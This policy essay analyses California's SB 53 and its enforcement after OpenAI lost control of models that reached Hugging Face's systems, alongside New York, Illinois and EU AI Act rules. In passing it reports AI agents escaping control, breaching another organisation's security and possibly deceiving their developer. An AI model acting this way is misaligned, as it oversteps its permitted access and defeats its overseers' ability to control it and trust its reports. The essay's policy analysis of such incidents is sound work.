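The table above shows why. OpenAI had lost control of the models, but nobody reported an injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind of incident requires no injury, so a determined prosecutor might have argued that the models had deceived OpenAI about what they were doing. But the prosecutor would also have had to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgment, and the state read its law narrowly.

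The critics who had called SB 53 too weak could fairly claim this as a success, though their published examples were mostly about other risks. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that Newsom should have accepted the earlier one, SB 1047. Its final text would have required a report within 72 hours of some incidents in which a model acted on its own, but only if they clearly increased the risk of a critical harm, a condition that would also have left room for argument.

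When lawmakers narrow a bill, its opponents rarely have to account for what the public loses. Here the loss was modest, because OpenAI disclosed the incident even though no rule required it to. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta also voluntarily disclosed similar incidents within days. But a company that doesn't disclose the next incident might still be within the law.

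In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the company as saying that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". He also reports a suspicion that such rules would benefit OpenAI because smaller rivals could less easily afford them.

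OpenAI's proposal is itself open to a worst-case reading. The behaviour it describes would include a model testing a bank's defences at the bank's request, because the description doesn't mention permission. Adding the word "unauthorised" would fix this.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a broader allegation in September. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. The company committed to assessing each new model on cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assigning it one of three risk tiers in each area. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports on the major models released since, including GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three violations during the year.

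OpenAI had assessed those models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. It told Fortune that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer one explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. Much of this is acceptable on a charitable reading, since the company did test the models and publish results, but the missing assessment of loss of control is harder to explain, especially two months after the incident at Hugging Face.

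This allegation would be a better first test of SB 53 than the incident was, because the duty is clear and anyone can check the evidence by comparing the framework with the reports. But the Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53, so enforcement is up to the attorney general. Even if a court found three violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million.

### Which laws the state used

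Officials in other states had already begun to act. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, although Alabama has no law like SB 53.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served his own subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) said that his department was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law. He sued on 16 November.

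The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older statutes rather than SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which has its roots in the 1930s and bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a section of the Civil Code from 1872 that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is something that interferes with rights a whole community shares.

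| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general, some local prosecutors, and private parties who have lost money or property | Public officials, and private people with a special injury |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation | None |
| Other remedies | None in the penalty section | Court orders and repayment | An order to end the nuisance, sometimes at the defendant's expense |

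SB 53 may still matter in the case. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice, so Bonta could use a violation of SB 53 to prove his claim. In his introduction, he accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. He also argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, a claim that doesn't depend on any AI law.

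The older laws are in some ways more powerful. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. He says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but disclosed only 27 incidents. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. But as in White Castle's case, the sum depends mostly on how a judge counts violations. Judges can count misleading statements separately, and a company may have made the same statement many thousands of times. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, under the same law and a companion law on false advertising.

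Courts have also applied public nuisance law broadly. In 2014 a California judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to remove old lead paint from homes. An appeals court later reduced their liability, and they settled for $305 million.

Because Bonta did not sue under SB 53 alone, the case is better evidence for Dickinson's view that general law can deal with new technology than for how a prosecutor reads SB 53. It also weakens any claim that California left AI companies alone when it vetoed SB 1047. But the word "unfair" in the existing law is much vaguer than anything in SB 53, so critics worried about prosecutors' discretion had more to fear from that law, though the word received little attention in the debate over AI bills.

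OpenAI objected to how California used its discretion. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesman, Drew Pusateri, who complained that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. Ball had warned that what matters is whose discretion is decisive. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents but are not defendants. Bonta can answer that OpenAI's incident was the best known and that, by his account, the company gave his investigators little beyond public information. The court has not ruled on the facts.

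Private groups had sued a few days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The plaintiffs, who include the consumer group Public Citizen, want court orders rather than damages. Their suit may fail at the start, since private plaintiffs under this law have to show that they lost money or property. But giving only the attorney general the power to enforce a law may not prevent private suits, because California courts have sometimes let private plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce a statute that gives them no right to sue. Nobody knows yet whether they would allow that for SB 53.

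### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have enacted laws that also rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute generally favours free markets, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

New York's law takes effect in January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeated violation can cost up to $3 million. A company that works in all three states will probably follow the strictest deadline everywhere, so California's 15 days may soon matter little. The definition of an incident matters more, since a short deadline doesn't help if the event doesn't count as one.

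### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model there, including American companies, to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models that may pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, must also test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, about 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

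In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to go. The following month more than 150 European executives warned in an open letter that the draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause.

The European Commission tried to calm them that month with a voluntary code of practice, which gives developers one way to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code went far beyond the act. The Commission promised to work with companies that signed, and said it would not treat them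 as lawbreakers if they did not meet every commitment immediately.

The European Commission published guidelines on points that had worried critics of SB 1047. Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A regulator can settle such questions before a dispute reaches court, although the guidelines do not bind judges.

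The duties on new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes, take a model off the market and impose fines. It is not known to have fined any model developer in the first four months.

That silence is weak evidence of what the Commission will do. It opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. The GDPR's largest fines also took years. When X's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, the Commission, like officials in California, used an existing law. It opened another case under the Digital Services Act in January 2026 because its powers over AI models had not yet begun.

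Warnings that companies would leave Europe have mostly not come true, since the major American developers still sell their models there. Meta, however, does not license the image-processing versions of Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 to companies based in the EU. It blamed unpredictable European regulation, but its complaints at the time were largely about the GDPR, so the AI Act can explain only part of the decision.

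### Delays to the high-risk rules

The act's strictest general rules are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, decides who gets a loan or marks exams. Providers must manage risks, keep records, use suitable data and arrange for human oversight. These rules were due to apply from August 2026.

The European standards bodies did not finish the technical standards in time, so companies had no agreed way to meet their duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus package, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the governments agreed on new dates. Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The negotiators also agreed to ban AI systems made to produce sexual images of people without their consent.

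As in Colorado, lawmakers backed down before anyone had to comply. But Europe postponed the duties without dropping them, so predictions about hiring and credit software can still be checked from about 2028. Privacy and consumer groups objected that the delay rewarded companies for not preparing. That criticism is fair for companies that ignored the deadline, but a small firm could hardly have followed standards that nobody had written.

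### What Europe counts as an incident

The AI Act and its code of practice differ on which incidents developers must report. The act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An intrusion into another company's computers might not meet this definition. The code separately covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which companies must report within five days.

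A company that rejects the code can therefore argue that it owes fewer reports, which gives some substance to Kaplan's complaint. But a company that loses control of a model might have exposed personal data, which could breach a fundamental right and so be reportable even under the act's own definition.

The act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, so companies could argue that an incident during testing is exempt. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If a model reaches a stranger's server during a laboratory test, lawyers could argue that the test had become a real-world one, though no court has considered this.

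California's definition of a reportable incident depends on whether someone was hurt, and Europe's depends partly on what kind of interest was harmed. A broader definition would catch more near misses, but it could also bring officials more reports than they can handle. Companies would then report anything doubtful, much as websites remove anything doubtful after a complaint. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information and how detailed the frameworks must be. They think the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and they describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws.

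### Evidence from less than a year

Some predictions can already be checked. Developers kept releasing frontier models after SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI alone released several. The reporting threshold was too high to cover an incident that led fifteen states to write to the company involved. The law's main duty, that developers follow their own frameworks, led to two public accusations in nine months.

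No one can yet tell whether California Attorney General Rob Bonta will enforce SB 53 strictly, because no public case has depended on it. The lack of cases isn't evidence of restraint, since Illinois's and Texas's biometric laws also led to few cases in their early years. Outsiders also can't tell how well companies report incidents, because SB 53 exempts their reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without company names, which will at least show how many reports it received.

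Any chilling effect would be even harder to see. A developer might have written a vaguer framework, or dropped a test whose results it would have had to publish, without the public knowing. Startups are mostly exempt, so the fear that the law would drive them out of the market can be tested properly only when some of them approach $500 million in revenue.

### The November 2026 proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much stronger federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block training it considered too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

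David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's, for instance by keeping competitors out. Some people had suspected OpenAI of the same motive when it asked California for a stricter law.

A supporter can read the outline as a set of limits on a few companies at a dangerous stage. Anthropic would have to obey the rules too, and the waiting period would set back the leading developers the most. Sacks's objection is about who would gain. Outside evaluators and repeated risk assessments cost roughly the same for large and small companies, so a newcomer would spend a larger share of its income on them.

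A worst-case reading is more plausible here than for SB 53, which punishes a company after it breaks a promise. A power to block training could work like the nuclear licensing that Ball cited, depending on how the drafters of a bill wrote it. If a developer needed permission before training a model, an official could stop the project by delaying. If the government instead had to object within a fixed time, training would go ahead unless it did so.
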